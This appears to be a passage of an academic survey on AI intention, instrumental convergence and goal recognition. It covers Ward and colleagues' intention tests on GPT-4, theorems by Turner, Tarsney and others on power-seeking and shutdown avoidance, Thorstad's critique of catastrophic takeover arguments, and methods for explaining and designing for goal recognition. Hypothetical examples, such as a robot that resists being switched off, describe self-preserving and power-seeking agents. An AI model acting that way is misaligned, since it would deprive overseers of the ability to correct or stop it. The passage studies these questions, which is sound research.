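The set Y allows for actions done for several reasons. Alice donates to charity because she wants to help people, look generous and get a tax deduction, and she also ends up on the charity's mailing list. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 5, so donating is worth 12 − 5 = 7. If she could have one benefit without donating, keeping her money would be worth 4, which is less than 7, but with two benefits it would be worth 8. Any two benefits are therefore a smallest sufficient set. Each benefit belongs to such a pair, so she intends all three. She does not intend to join the mailing list, because it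 belongs to no smallest sufficient set.

Judging intention separately in each setting excludes outcomes that happen by luck. Ward and colleagues describe a recommendation program that earns utility whenever a user watches something. In some settings, the user falls asleep with the app running, which counts as watching whatever the program shows. The program doesn't intentionally cause watching in those settings, because its choice makes no difference there.

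The same test identifies instrumental goals. Suppose a robot has to fetch coffee, which requires getting beans, operating the espresso machine and resisting any attempt to switch it off before it has finished. A policy that leaves out getting the beans normally produces no coffee, but it would be just as good as the robot's policy if the beans were guaranteed, so the robot intends to get the beans. The same reasoning applies to operating the machine and staying switched on. Although nobody gave the robot a goal of staying on, that goal follows from its goal of delivering coffee when someone might switch it off.

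The diagram alone can rule out some intentions. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows runs from its decision to that outcome and on to its utility. No path leads from Alice's car to Bob's utility, so Bob can't have intended to destroy the car. If such a path does exist, the agent would intend the outcome under some choice of functions and probabilities, but may not under the actual ones.

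The answer also depends on the reference set, which the person applying the definition has to choose. On the grid, a robot that starts east on its way to C passes through (1,0). A route that starts north is equally short, so it is just as good even without a guarantee that the robot reaches (1,0). By that comparison, the robot didn't intend to pass through (1,0). Comparing its route with a policy that skips the first move and makes the other seven gives a different answer. That policy reaches C only if something else puts the robot at (1,0), so the cell counts as an intended step. Both answers are reasonable because the robot had to make a first move but didn't have to go east.

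A wrong model gives wrong intentions even when the objective is right. Ward and colleagues normally take the diagram to represent the agent's beliefs, and illustrate why with an old philosophical example. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. An accurate diagram has one variable for the pedestrian and the uncle, so Louis appears to have caused what he wanted. But Louis believes they are different people, so a diagram of his beliefs has a separate variable for each and shows that he did not intend to kill the pedestrian.

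### Testing the definition on behaviour

An engineer can't read such a diagram from a trained network, so Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural version of the definition. It replaces the inequality with a test of whether the agent changes its policy when the tester fixes the outcome. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always acts optimally, even when its environment is changed, and switches policies only for a strict gain in utility. The tester has to observe the agent's behaviour but doesn't need to know its utility.

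Their first example reinterprets earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. Researchers trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not by itself enough reason for its usual behaviour. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end once it had the coin. By the behavioural definition, only the second agent intended to get the coin, although both would have collected it on a level with the coin at the far right.

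A strict test would also check smaller and larger sets of outcomes, which Ward and colleagues say is infeasible in practice.

They then tried GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, and edited its prompts to fix outcomes:

| Situation | Usual response | Outcome fixed by the prompt | New response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user with symptoms of a heart attack asks about chewing aspirin | Call for emergency help | An ambulance is on its way | Chew an aspirin, unless allergic |
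| The model has to make the user say "banana" | Hints at a yellow fruit | The user has said "banana" | Stops hinting |
| The same | Hints at a yellow fruit | The user has said "apple" | Keeps hinting |

Ward and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 intended the user to seek help in the first case and to say "banana" in the others, but never to say "apple". In another version, they told the model that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". The model hinted at monkeys until the user said "monkey", then hinted at bananas, as expected if getting the user to say "monkey" was an instrumental goal.

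These demonstrations use a few chosen prompts, and one shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Its behaviour changed when the prompt fixed the outcome, so a naive application of the test implies that it had intended to teach him to make explosives. The responses fit two explanations. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the prompt named it, in which case it had no such intention. Or it may have recognised them all along, and the new wording made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

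An edited prompt can therefore change the model's information or priorities as well as the outcome the edit was meant to fix. The test is also very permissive. A thermostat stops heating once the room is warm, so by the behavioural definition it intends to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that the definition covers a wide range of systems, and say it is more appropriate for systems that better fit the model of a rational agent.

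### Goals that would serve almost any goal

The coffee robot would resist being switched off, and a robot fetching tea would have the same reason to. They illustrate instrumental convergence, the thesis that some instrumental goals help achieve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the best-known version in 2012. The usual examples of such goals are survival, resources, information, self-improvement and keeping one's final goals unchanged. If the thesis holds, someone could predict part of an agent's behaviour without having seen it act or knowing its objective.

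Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to prove a version of it. They use Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. The agent's actions determine the probabilities of the next state. They keep the states and actions fixed and ask how the best policy changes with the rewards.

Suppose the warehouse robot can switch itself off for good, or stay on and then park permanently at A or B. It maximises its average reward over an unlimited time, so only its final state matters. Give the three final states rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in every possible order:

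| Off | At A | At B | Best first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |

Staying on is best in four of the six cases because it leads to two of the three final states. The argument works for other numbers too, because swapping the rewards for "off" and "at A" turns any set of rewards that favours switching off into one that favours staying on.

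Turner and colleagues' proof relies mainly on swapping the labels of states. They compare two sets of long-run outcomes, where each outcome describes how often the agent ends up in each state. Their theorem requires that the larger set contain a copy of the smaller one after some labels are swapped, and that the agent's other relevant long-run outcomes share no states with either set. The larger set then contains the outcome with the best average reward for at least as many permutations of the rewards as the smaller set does. If the larger set also has a useful outcome with no counterpart in the smaller one, then for some rewards it contains the best outcome for strictly more permutations.

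"Most" therefore means "at least as many for as against", which can be only half. The theorem also assumes a finite environment that the agent can fully observe, and an optimal policy. The result also depends on how much the agent values future reward. A robot that cared only about its next state would compare the reward for being off with the reward for the first cell on its way to A or B, and the permutations would split evenly.

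Avoiding shutdown is an important special case. In a typical model, being off is a single state that the agent can never leave, while an agent that stays on can still reach many others. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who dies right away can reach only one final screen, but a player who survives can still reach thousands of outcomes. Most ways of assigning rewards therefore favour survival, even though most of them look nothing like the game's normal scoring.

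To connect this with power, Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to get what it wants from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the best total reward the agent can achieve from s with a discount factor of γ, and E averages over the possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1 and γ is close to 1, the robot's power is 1/2 when it is off. In the first cell, where it can choose between two final states, its power is 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two such numbers.

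An action that leads to more power can be less likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues construct an environment where one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is optimal with a probability of 1/3 because it is a detour for most rewards. They also say their results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. Real tasks are usually only partly observable, and trained policies are rarely optimal.

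In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a weaker requirement, retargetability. A decision-maker is retargetable if changing some parameter, such as its reward function, can switch it from one outcome to another. For example, a toy program takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. It chooses B for five of the six numbers without optimising anything. Retargetable decision-makers tend to end up in the larger set of outcomes, where the tendency is again measured by counting parameters. The result does not cover a program that always chooses A, because changing its parameter has no effect on its choice.

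### Which options give more power?

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, drops the assumption that an agent collects rewards along the way. His agent moves through a finite decision tree of choices and chance events until it reaches an outcome, and it maximises the expected value of a utility function over outcomes. He represents ignorance about the agent's final goals by drawing this function at random. The draw must treat all outcomes alike, must not rule out any range of utilities, and must have no chance of producing an agent indifferent between all outcomes.

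For Tarsney, power is the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries, where a lottery gives a probability for each outcome. He makes "a wide range" precise in four ways and proves how likely a random agent is to choose the more powerful of two options:

| An option gives more power if its lotteries… | A random agent is… |
|---|---|
| include all of the other's, and more | more likely than not to choose it |
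| extend beyond the other's in every direction | almost certain to choose it |
| include all of the other's, and more, after relabelling the outcomes | at least as likely to choose it as the other |
| extend beyond the other's in every direction, after relabelling | more likely than not to choose it |

The robot that could park at A or B fits the first row if it can still switch itself off later, because staying on then keeps every option open and adds two. If no outcomes are tied, the robot prefers to park in two thirds of cases. In the other third it prefers to be off and can switch off now or later, so if it picks at random, it initially stays on in 5/6 of all cases. An example for the second row is a resource that raises from 50% to 80% an agent's chance of bringing about the outcome it chooses, with the remaining probability split equally among the other outcomes. Any agent that prefers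 some outcomes to others would want this resource.

Gallow is more sceptical in *Instrumental Divergence*. He finds that even randomly chosen desires bias a rational agent, for example towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its desires. But he warns that some definitions of power make it useful by definition, so that calling it useful is uninteresting. Tarsney accepts that his first two results are elementary, but argues that they still matter because they imply that an agent may give something up or take a risk to gain power, and because they cover more specific goals such as survival and free information.

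The more serious limitation is that many pairs of options can't be ranked. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power, or by anything else, could reliably predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. His proof contrasts two kinds of control. With four possible outcomes, for example, one option lets the agent eliminate one outcome, leaving a 1/3 chance of each of the others. The other option lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest.

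| Agent | Expected utility of eliminating one | Expected utility of raising one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the others 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the others 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Which option gives more power depends on what the agent wants to do with it, so an observer who knows nothing about the agent's utilities can't say which it is more likely to choose. Real choices usually involve such trade-offs, so Tarsney expects the convergence results to have limited predictive value in a world where many parties limit each other's power. The results would be more useful for predicting the behavior of an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would want that power unless the downsides were very large or their prospects were already very good.

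### From useful to likely

Even if power would help with most goals, it doesn't follow that a particular agent will pursue it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits the thesis into three claims of increasing strength:

1. Certain things would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things.
3. They are likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

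Thorstad disputes the third claim, which he says arguments for catastrophe depend on. An agent with several goals may refuse to sacrifice the others for one of them. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly objects that convergence scenarios tend to imagine an agent with a single overriding goal.

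He makes three objections to the theorems of Turner and colleagues. The first is that the theorems address a different question. A tendency to avoid shutdown would help explain why people couldn't stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try to. Turner and colleagues do conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they don't prove it.

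His second objection uses a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can move among but never leave. In the robot's case, Dreamland could have eight states, in which the robot does nothing but count sheep in slightly different ways. The robot then has ten possible final states, and entering Dreamland is best for 80% of the ways to order their rewards. If the theorem predicts behaviour, engineers could remove the danger by giving robots a Dreamland. But if a sensible robot would treat the eight states as one, then counting states is not a good guide to whether it would switch itself off.

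Defenders could reply that an agent's goals are more likely to distinguish between two bays than between eight ways of counting sheep. That seems right, but it assumes something about what agents want, and the theorem was supposed to hold without such an assumption.

Thorstad's third objection is that an agent acts on its own values, whatever permutations of those values would favour. He values helping an old lady across the street and disvalues robbing her. A person with those two values swapped is possible, but he could not easily have become that person. A warehouse could also program every robot to want to be off at the end of its shift. The robots would then all switch off, although four of the six orderings in the table favour staying on. Counting permutations predicts behaviour only if the way agents acquire their goals makes the permutations comparably likely.

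This seems to be the strongest of the three objections, but it leaves open how training distributes goals in practice. Thorstad is optimistic that capable systems will learn suitable values, partly because GPT-4o, when he asked, refused to consider giving everyone cancer to speed up research into a cure. That is weak evidence, since a model's account of what it would do can differ from what it does.

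Tarsney and Thorstad disagree less than their titles suggest:

| Step | Tarsney | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|
| Power would help with most possible goals | Proves several versions | Does not contest it |
| Agents with unknown goals tend to seek power | Accepts it where options can be ranked | Says that it needs further argument |
| Real agents' goals resemble random draws | Makes no claim | Doubts that permuted values are likely |
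| Agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity | Leaves it open | Finds the leading arguments inadequate |

Tarsney was responding to a 2024 version of Thorstad's criticism. He agrees that the earlier theorems depend on specific assumptions about rewards and environments, and says he aims only to partly defend one premise of the argument for catastrophe. He adds that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough reason to worry. Thorstad could accept that and still ask why the probability should be anywhere near 50%.

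*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies to Gallow by trying to derive the direction of an agent's incentive from premises about persistence, without counting goals or assuming a probability distribution over them. It concedes that the direction alone, without the size of the incentive, doesn't predict what the agent will do.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler, also challenges one item on the list of convergent goals, goal preservation. It argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent does not fail to take the means to a goal merely by abandoning it. This conflicts with Gallow's finding. Tarsney's framework can't settle the dispute, because he assumes agents are certain that their utilities will never change.

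Convergence results thus describe a class of agents, not the goal of any one agent, and they depend on how goals are counted or weighted. The more widely useful an instrumental goal is, the less it reveals about the final goal behind it. Suppose the visitor considers the six orderings of the robot's rewards equally likely, and then sees the robot choose to stay on. He can rule out the two orderings that put "off" first. Of the four that remain, two favour A and two favour B, so he has learned nothing about which bay the robot prefers.

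## Explaining a recogniser's verdict and making goals easier to recognise

Suppose the visitor runs a goal recogniser, which reports that the robot is probably going to C, and a supervisor asks him why. She wants to know which of the robot's moves made C the most probable goal, so the engineer would not answer her question by giving the robot's reasons for going there. This kind of explanation needs observations, because they are the evidence for the verdict.

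### The weight of evidence

Alshehri, Miller and Vered (2023), in *Explainable Goal Recognition*, build such explanations from a quantity called the weight of evidence. For two goals g and g′ and the first i observed actions Oᵢ, it is

woe(g/g′) = log [P(Oᵢ | g) / P(Oᵢ | g′)] = log [P(g | Oᵢ) / P(g′ | Oᵢ)]

The two forms are equal when both goals have the same prior. A positive weight favours g, a negative one favours g′, and zero favours neither. The method needs only the observations and each goal's probability after each observation, so it works with any recogniser that gives probabilities.

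Suppose the robot on the grid moves two cells east and then one north. Using cost differences with β = 1 and equal priors, the recogniser now gives C a probability of 0.78, A 0.19 and B 0.03. Before the move north, the likelihoods of C and A were 0.50 and 0.88, so the weight for C over A was ln(0.50/0.88) = −0.57. The move north cuts the likelihood of A to 0.12, which raises the weight to ln(0.50/0.12) = 1.43.

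The method answers two questions from these weights:

1. **"Why C?"** It cites the action with the highest weight: "Because the robot moved north from (2,0)."
2. **"Why not A?"** It finds the action with the lowest positive weight for C over A, which here is the same move. A planner then finds a route to A from the cell the robot was in just before that move, and the method reports the first step: "If it were going to A, it would have moved east from (2,0)."

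Like the recogniser's explanation, a BDI agent's contrastive explanation compares what happened with an alternative. But it gives the agent's own reasons for its choice, while the recogniser's explanation gives only an observer's reasons for believing something about the agent.

The idea of citing one telling action came from studying people's explanations. *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* analyses 864 explanations people gave of play in the video games Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, and StarCraft, a strategy game.

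The formula measures the total evidence so far, not how much each action added. In a worked example by Alshehri and colleagues, the weights for the predicted goal over one rival are 0.28, 0.51, 0.69 and 0.85 after the fifth to eighth actions. To answer "why?", the method selects the eighth action, which has the highest total but added only 0.16, less than any of the other three. The choice is defensible here because the eighth action is also the only one that separates the predicted goal from another rival. But if a recogniser's confidence rises steadily, the method will always cite the latest action, even if an earlier one added much more evidence.

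In tests on eight domains, producing the explanations added between about 2% and 45% to the recogniser's running time. Planning the alternative action took most of the extra time.

### Do the explanations help people?

Alshehri and colleagues first compared the method's answers with people's. Three graduate students watched 15 Sokoban clips, saw which goals the recogniser had predicted, and marked the moves that best explained the prediction. The method's answers to "why?" fully matched theirs in 11 clips, and its answers to "why not?" did so in 14.

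In one clip where the students and the method disagreed, the method's answer was the last of eight moves, while the students chose the second, when the player first moved away from the rival goals. Alshehri and colleagues suggest that the students confused the two questions, and report that the students preferred the method's answers when they saw both sets of answers. The students may instead have been looking for the turning point, which the highest total doesn't identify.

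In a second study, 60 people recruited online tried to identify a player's goal in six clips, and half of them received explanations. That half scored higher, though the difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.05). They also rated the recogniser as more reliable and safer, but their ratings of its predictability and their confidence in it were not significantly higher. The other half received no explanation, so the study can't show whether this kind of explanation is better than another.

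It also leaves open whether explanations help people reject a wrong verdict. If the robot is heading for a charging point that isn't on the list, the recogniser may still choose C, and the method will explain that choice as it would a correct one.

### Evidence without a verdict

Alshehri, Alotaibi and colleagues (2025), in *A Hypothesis-Driven Approach to Explainable Goal Recognition*, tried leaving the verdict out. Their version shows people the evidence for and against every goal and lets them decide. It compares each goal with all the others together:

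woe(g) = log [P(g | Oᵢ) / (1 − P(g | Oᵢ)) × (1 − P(g)) / P(g)]

After the robot's first move east on the grid, the weights are 1.05 for A, −1.76 for B and 0 for C. The move supports A and counts against B, but leaves the probability of C at 1/3. The new version corrects the problem with totals only for evidence against a goal, where it cites the action that caused the largest drop in weight. As evidence for a goal, it still cites the action with the highest total.

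The study asked 275 people to judge where a ship was going and whether to send the coast guard. The recogniser was right only half the time. One group saw only the evidence. The other two saw the recogniser's verdict with the 2023 explanations, either with or without probabilities. The table counts the scenarios, out of six, in which the evidence-only group's judgements were significantly more or less accurate:

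| Task | Compared with verdict and probabilities | Compared with verdict alone |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the ship going? | Better in 1, worse in 0 | Better in 3, worse in 3 |
| Should the coast guard go? | Better in 2, worse in 0 | Better in 1, worse in 2 |

Alshehri and colleagues conclude that their version improves accuracy in complex scenarios. This is partly true for the ship's destination, where their version did worse than the verdict alone in three scenarios, including both of those they designed to be simple. The results for the coast guard don't follow this pattern.

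The effect on reliance is clearer. People who saw only the evidence misjudged the destination less often when the recogniser was wrong, but more often when it was right. Whether hiding the verdict helps overall therefore depends on how accurate the recogniser is. With one that is right 95% of the time, hiding it would probably do more harm than good. People also found a plain verdict with an explanation more satisfying.

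### Explanations that criticise the verdict

da Silva Ferreira, Zukerman and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Impact and Critique Explanations of Predictions made by a Goal Recognizer*, keep the verdict but add any evidence against it. Their "impact" explanation lists the most probable goals and the actions that raised their probabilities most. It measures the contribution of action oₜ as a change rather than a total:

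C(oₜ, G) = [P(G | Oₜ) − P(G | Oₜ₋₁)] × γ^(T−t)

Here T is the number of actions so far, and a γ below 1 gives earlier actions less weight. The "critique" explanation adds a check in which a planner works out which requirements each action achieved or made easier to achieve, and the program compares these with each goal's requirements. This check doesn't use the recogniser's probabilities.

In one example, three planetary rovers are collecting rock and soil for one of six missions. The recogniser gives missions 2 and 6 the highest probabilities, 24% and 23%. But one rover has just driven to a place that neither mission needs it to visit. The critique identifies this mismatch and shows that every action so far would help with missions 1 and 4.

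In the study, which produced 141 valid surveys, people rated how likely each mission was on a scale from 1 to 7. These are the average ratings for the correct missions among people who saw only critiques:

| Recogniser's top two missions | After seeing the prediction | After reading the critique |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 5.09 | 5.56 |
| One right | 4.60 | 4.98 |
| Both wrong | 4.23 | 4.23 |

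People stuck with the recogniser's prediction even when the critique showed its flaws. Critiques did not significantly change the ratings of incorrect missions, and impact explanations did not significantly change any rating. But people who saw both types of explanation side by side preferred the critique on five of six measures, including how well it helped them judge when to trust the recogniser.

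da Silva Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge that their critiques may have been too mild, or the paid participants not engaged enough. They also say the result casts doubt on evaluations that rely only on people's opinions of explanations. That criticism applies to the trust ratings in the Sokoban study too.

### Choosing actions that reveal the goal

An actor can make recognition easier by choosing actions that fit its own goal better than they fit other possible goals. Researchers call this legible planning. A deceptive actor does the opposite, but both use the same kind of model of the observer.

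On the grid, a robot heading for C can become more legible at no cost. The table gives the observer's probability for C on two of the 70 shortest routes, using cost differences with β = 1:

| Moves made | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the southern edge | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Alternating east and north | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

A robot heading for A has only one shortest route, and any move north would make A look less likely. Its goal can become easier to recognise only if robots heading for C avoid the southern edge and the observer knows this.

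Persiani and Hellström, in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, find legible plans without a special planner:

1. An existing planner generates up to 200 different plans for the actor's goal.
2. The program translates each plan into the domain model that it thinks the observer uses.
3. After every step of the plan, a goal recogniser in that model computes the probabilities the observer would give to each goal.
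4. The program scores the plan by how close these probabilities are, on average, to certainty about the real goal. It then subtracts a penalty γ for each action and picks the plan with the best score.

Step 2 matters when the actor and observer know different things. In one example, a robot searches a building while a commander outside follows it on a map that shows no obstacles. The robot takes a harder route that stays away from the other rooms, so that its destination is clear on the commander's map.

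Persiani and Hellström tested the method in nine domains. The table shows results for five of them when the observer sees everything. Each pair of numbers gives the chosen plan's legibility and length, relative to those of an optimal plan:

| Domain | No length penalty | γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Delivering packages | 3.08, 3.21 | 1.43, 1.17 |
| Stacking blocks | 2.44, 6.24 | 1.24, 2.54 |
| Ferry carrying cars | 1.58, 1.30 | 1.16, 1.08 |
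| Keys on a grid | 1.03, 1.35 | 1.00, 1.22 |
| Attacks on servers | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |

Without a penalty, some plans included loops of actions that served only to signal the goal. A small penalty removed much of the extra length, but also much of the gain. In two of the five domains, there was almost nothing to gain.

These scores come from the same kind of recogniser that the program used to choose the plans, so they don't show that a person would recognise the goals sooner. Earlier work on robot arms provides some evidence from people. According to Persiani and Hellström, Dragan and colleagues found that people worked more fluently with an arm that moved legibly, and preferred legible movements to ones that followed the most efficient path.

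### Designing the environment

Legible planning requires a cooperative actor. Goal recognition design instead changes the environment before anyone acts, so that efficient actors reveal their goals early. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) introduced the problem and a measure called worst-case distinctiveness (wcd), which is the largest number of actions an actor can take on an optimal path before its goal becomes clear.

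To calculate it for two goals, one finds the longest sequence of actions that begins both an optimal plan for one and an optimal plan for the other. The wcd of the whole environment is the highest value for any pair of goals. These are the values on the grid:

| Pair of goals | Longest shared beginning | wcd |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | None | 0 |
| A and C | Four moves east | 4 |
| B and C | Four moves north | 4 |

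The wcd of the grid is therefore 4. It measures how long the visitor might have to watch before he could be sure of the agent's goal. Computing it requires a domain model and a list of goals but no observations, and the result does not identify any agent's goal.

The usual way to reduce wcd is to remove actions while keeping every goal reachable. On the grid, the warehouse could block the moves north from (2,0), (3,0) and (4,0) and the moves east from (0,2), (0,3) and (0,4). All three goals would keep their original costs, but every shortest route to C would now pass through (1,1). After one move east, the goal could still be A or C. A second move east would indicate A and a move north would indicate C, so wcd falls to 1. Removing moves can't reduce it to 0, because the starting cell has only two exits for three goals.

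The change reduces the number of shortest routes to C from 70 to 40, and sending them all through one cell could cause congestion in a busy warehouse. The change also works only if the robot takes a shortest route. A robot heading for C that mistakenly goes two cells east before turning back would look as if it were heading for A.

Keren and colleagues, in *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents*, extend the measure to actors that act inefficiently, whether deliberately or naively. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) works out the path that a particular imperfect agent would take to each goal, and counts the initial actions that all the paths share. Applied literally to the grid, that count would be 0, because the routes to A and B differ from the first move. But the visitor could still confuse A with C for four moves, so comparing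 goals in pairs seems safer when there are more than two.

Some actions may also be invisible to the observer. In *Goal Recognition Design with Nonobservable Actions*, wcd is the number of steps an actor can take before the visible part of its path reveals its goal, and designers can reduce it by adding sensors.

The worst case can be unrepresentative. If a robot picks a shortest route to C at random on the original grid, it makes an average of 1.6 ambiguous moves before its route rules out both A and B, and only one route in 35 leaves the goal ambiguous for four moves. *New Metrics and Algorithms for Stochastic Goal Recognition Design* proposes an expected-case measure that weights goals by their likelihood. This would suit a warehouse that sends most of its robots to C, but a security guard might still care more about the worst case.

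In *Plan Recognition Design*, Mirsky, Stern and colleagues (2017) measure how long it takes to identify the whole plan. Two routes to C can share their first six moves and differ only in the last two, so the grid's worst-case plan distinctiveness is 6. Identifying the plan never takes fewer observations than identifying the goal, but the two measures were always equal in two of the three plan libraries they tested, so a designer could use the simpler one there. Their program removes rules from a library instead of moves from a grid, and removing a single rule often came close to the best result.

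A designer can also try to make goals harder to recognise. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) calls this goal privacy and describes a search for environments in which plans for different goals look alike for as long as possible. This would suit the operator of a cash truck, or anyone else who doesn't want observers to work out their destination.

### Observers that move to see more

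An observer who can't change the environment may still be able to choose where to look. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an observer who can place one monitor on a map. A cell on the best routes to both possible goals is a poor choice, even if the actor is almost certain to pass through it, because a signal there would fit either goal.

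Suppose the warehouse robot is equally likely to be heading for A or C and picks a shortest route at random. A monitor at (1,0) would always detect a robot heading for A and would detect one heading for C half the time, so a signal would raise the probability of A to 0.67. A signal at (2,0) would raise it to 0.82, and one at (4,0) to 0.99, but by then a robot heading for A would have arrived. If the robot should have reached the monitor by now and there has been no signal, it can't be heading for A.

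Zhang and colleagues study an observer that moves around a grid and sees only part of it. The observer keeps a probability for every combination of the actor's position and goal, and updates these at each step:

1. For each possible position and goal, it predicts where the actor will go next.
2. It multiplies each result by the probability of what it saw from its own position, which may be nothing, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
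3. It adds up the probabilities over all positions to get a probability b(g) for each goal.
4. It chooses a move by simulating possible futures and looking for those with high values of Σ b(g)².

The observer wants to be confident in the right goal but doesn't know which one that is. The sum in step 4 is the observer's expected confidence in the right goal, because each goal's probability is weighted by the probability that the goal is the right one. The sum is 0.33 for three equally likely goals and 0.66 for goals with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

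In the tests, an actor crossed a grid with obstacles to one of three goals. It had private costs for different cells, so its route could look inefficient to the observer. The table shows how often the observer ended with a probability above 0.5 for the right goal, depending on the size of the grid and the starting distance between the two:

| Observer | Small, near | Small, far | Large, near | Large, far |
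|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 24% | 18% | 28% | 12% |
| Finds the actor and follows it | 66% | 34% | 54% | 16% |
| Tracks positions and goals, heads for the actor's likeliest position | 82% | 68% | 80% | 60% |
| Tracks positions and goals, simulates futures | 82% | 66% | 86% | 30% |

The first two observers use a conventional cost-based recogniser, which gets no information when the actor is out of sight. Zhang and colleagues also gave both kinds of recogniser the same sequences of observations, and the one that tracked positions and goals did better in every setting. They attribute most of this advantage to its use of failures to see the actor as evidence, which is similar to the use of missing actions in the space-station example.

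Planning ahead helped much less. Zhang and colleagues say their simulation method performs about as well as heading for the actor's most likely position, but on large grids with a distant actor, the simulation method succeeded half as often. It simulated only about four steps ahead there, which was often too few to find the actor. Its main advantage is that it doesn't need a rule designed for a particular domain.

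The experiments also assume that the actor ignores the observer, which is unlikely when a robot is following a person. An actor who noticed might speed up, take a misleading route, or wait for the observer to leave.

Zhang and colleagues describe work by Gall, Ruml and Keren in which the observer changes the environment while the actor is moving, to make the actor reveal its goal sooner. On the grid, after the robot's first move east, the visitor could block the way north from every point further east on the southern edge. A robot taking a shortest route to C would then have to turn north at once, so one that continued east would be heading for A.
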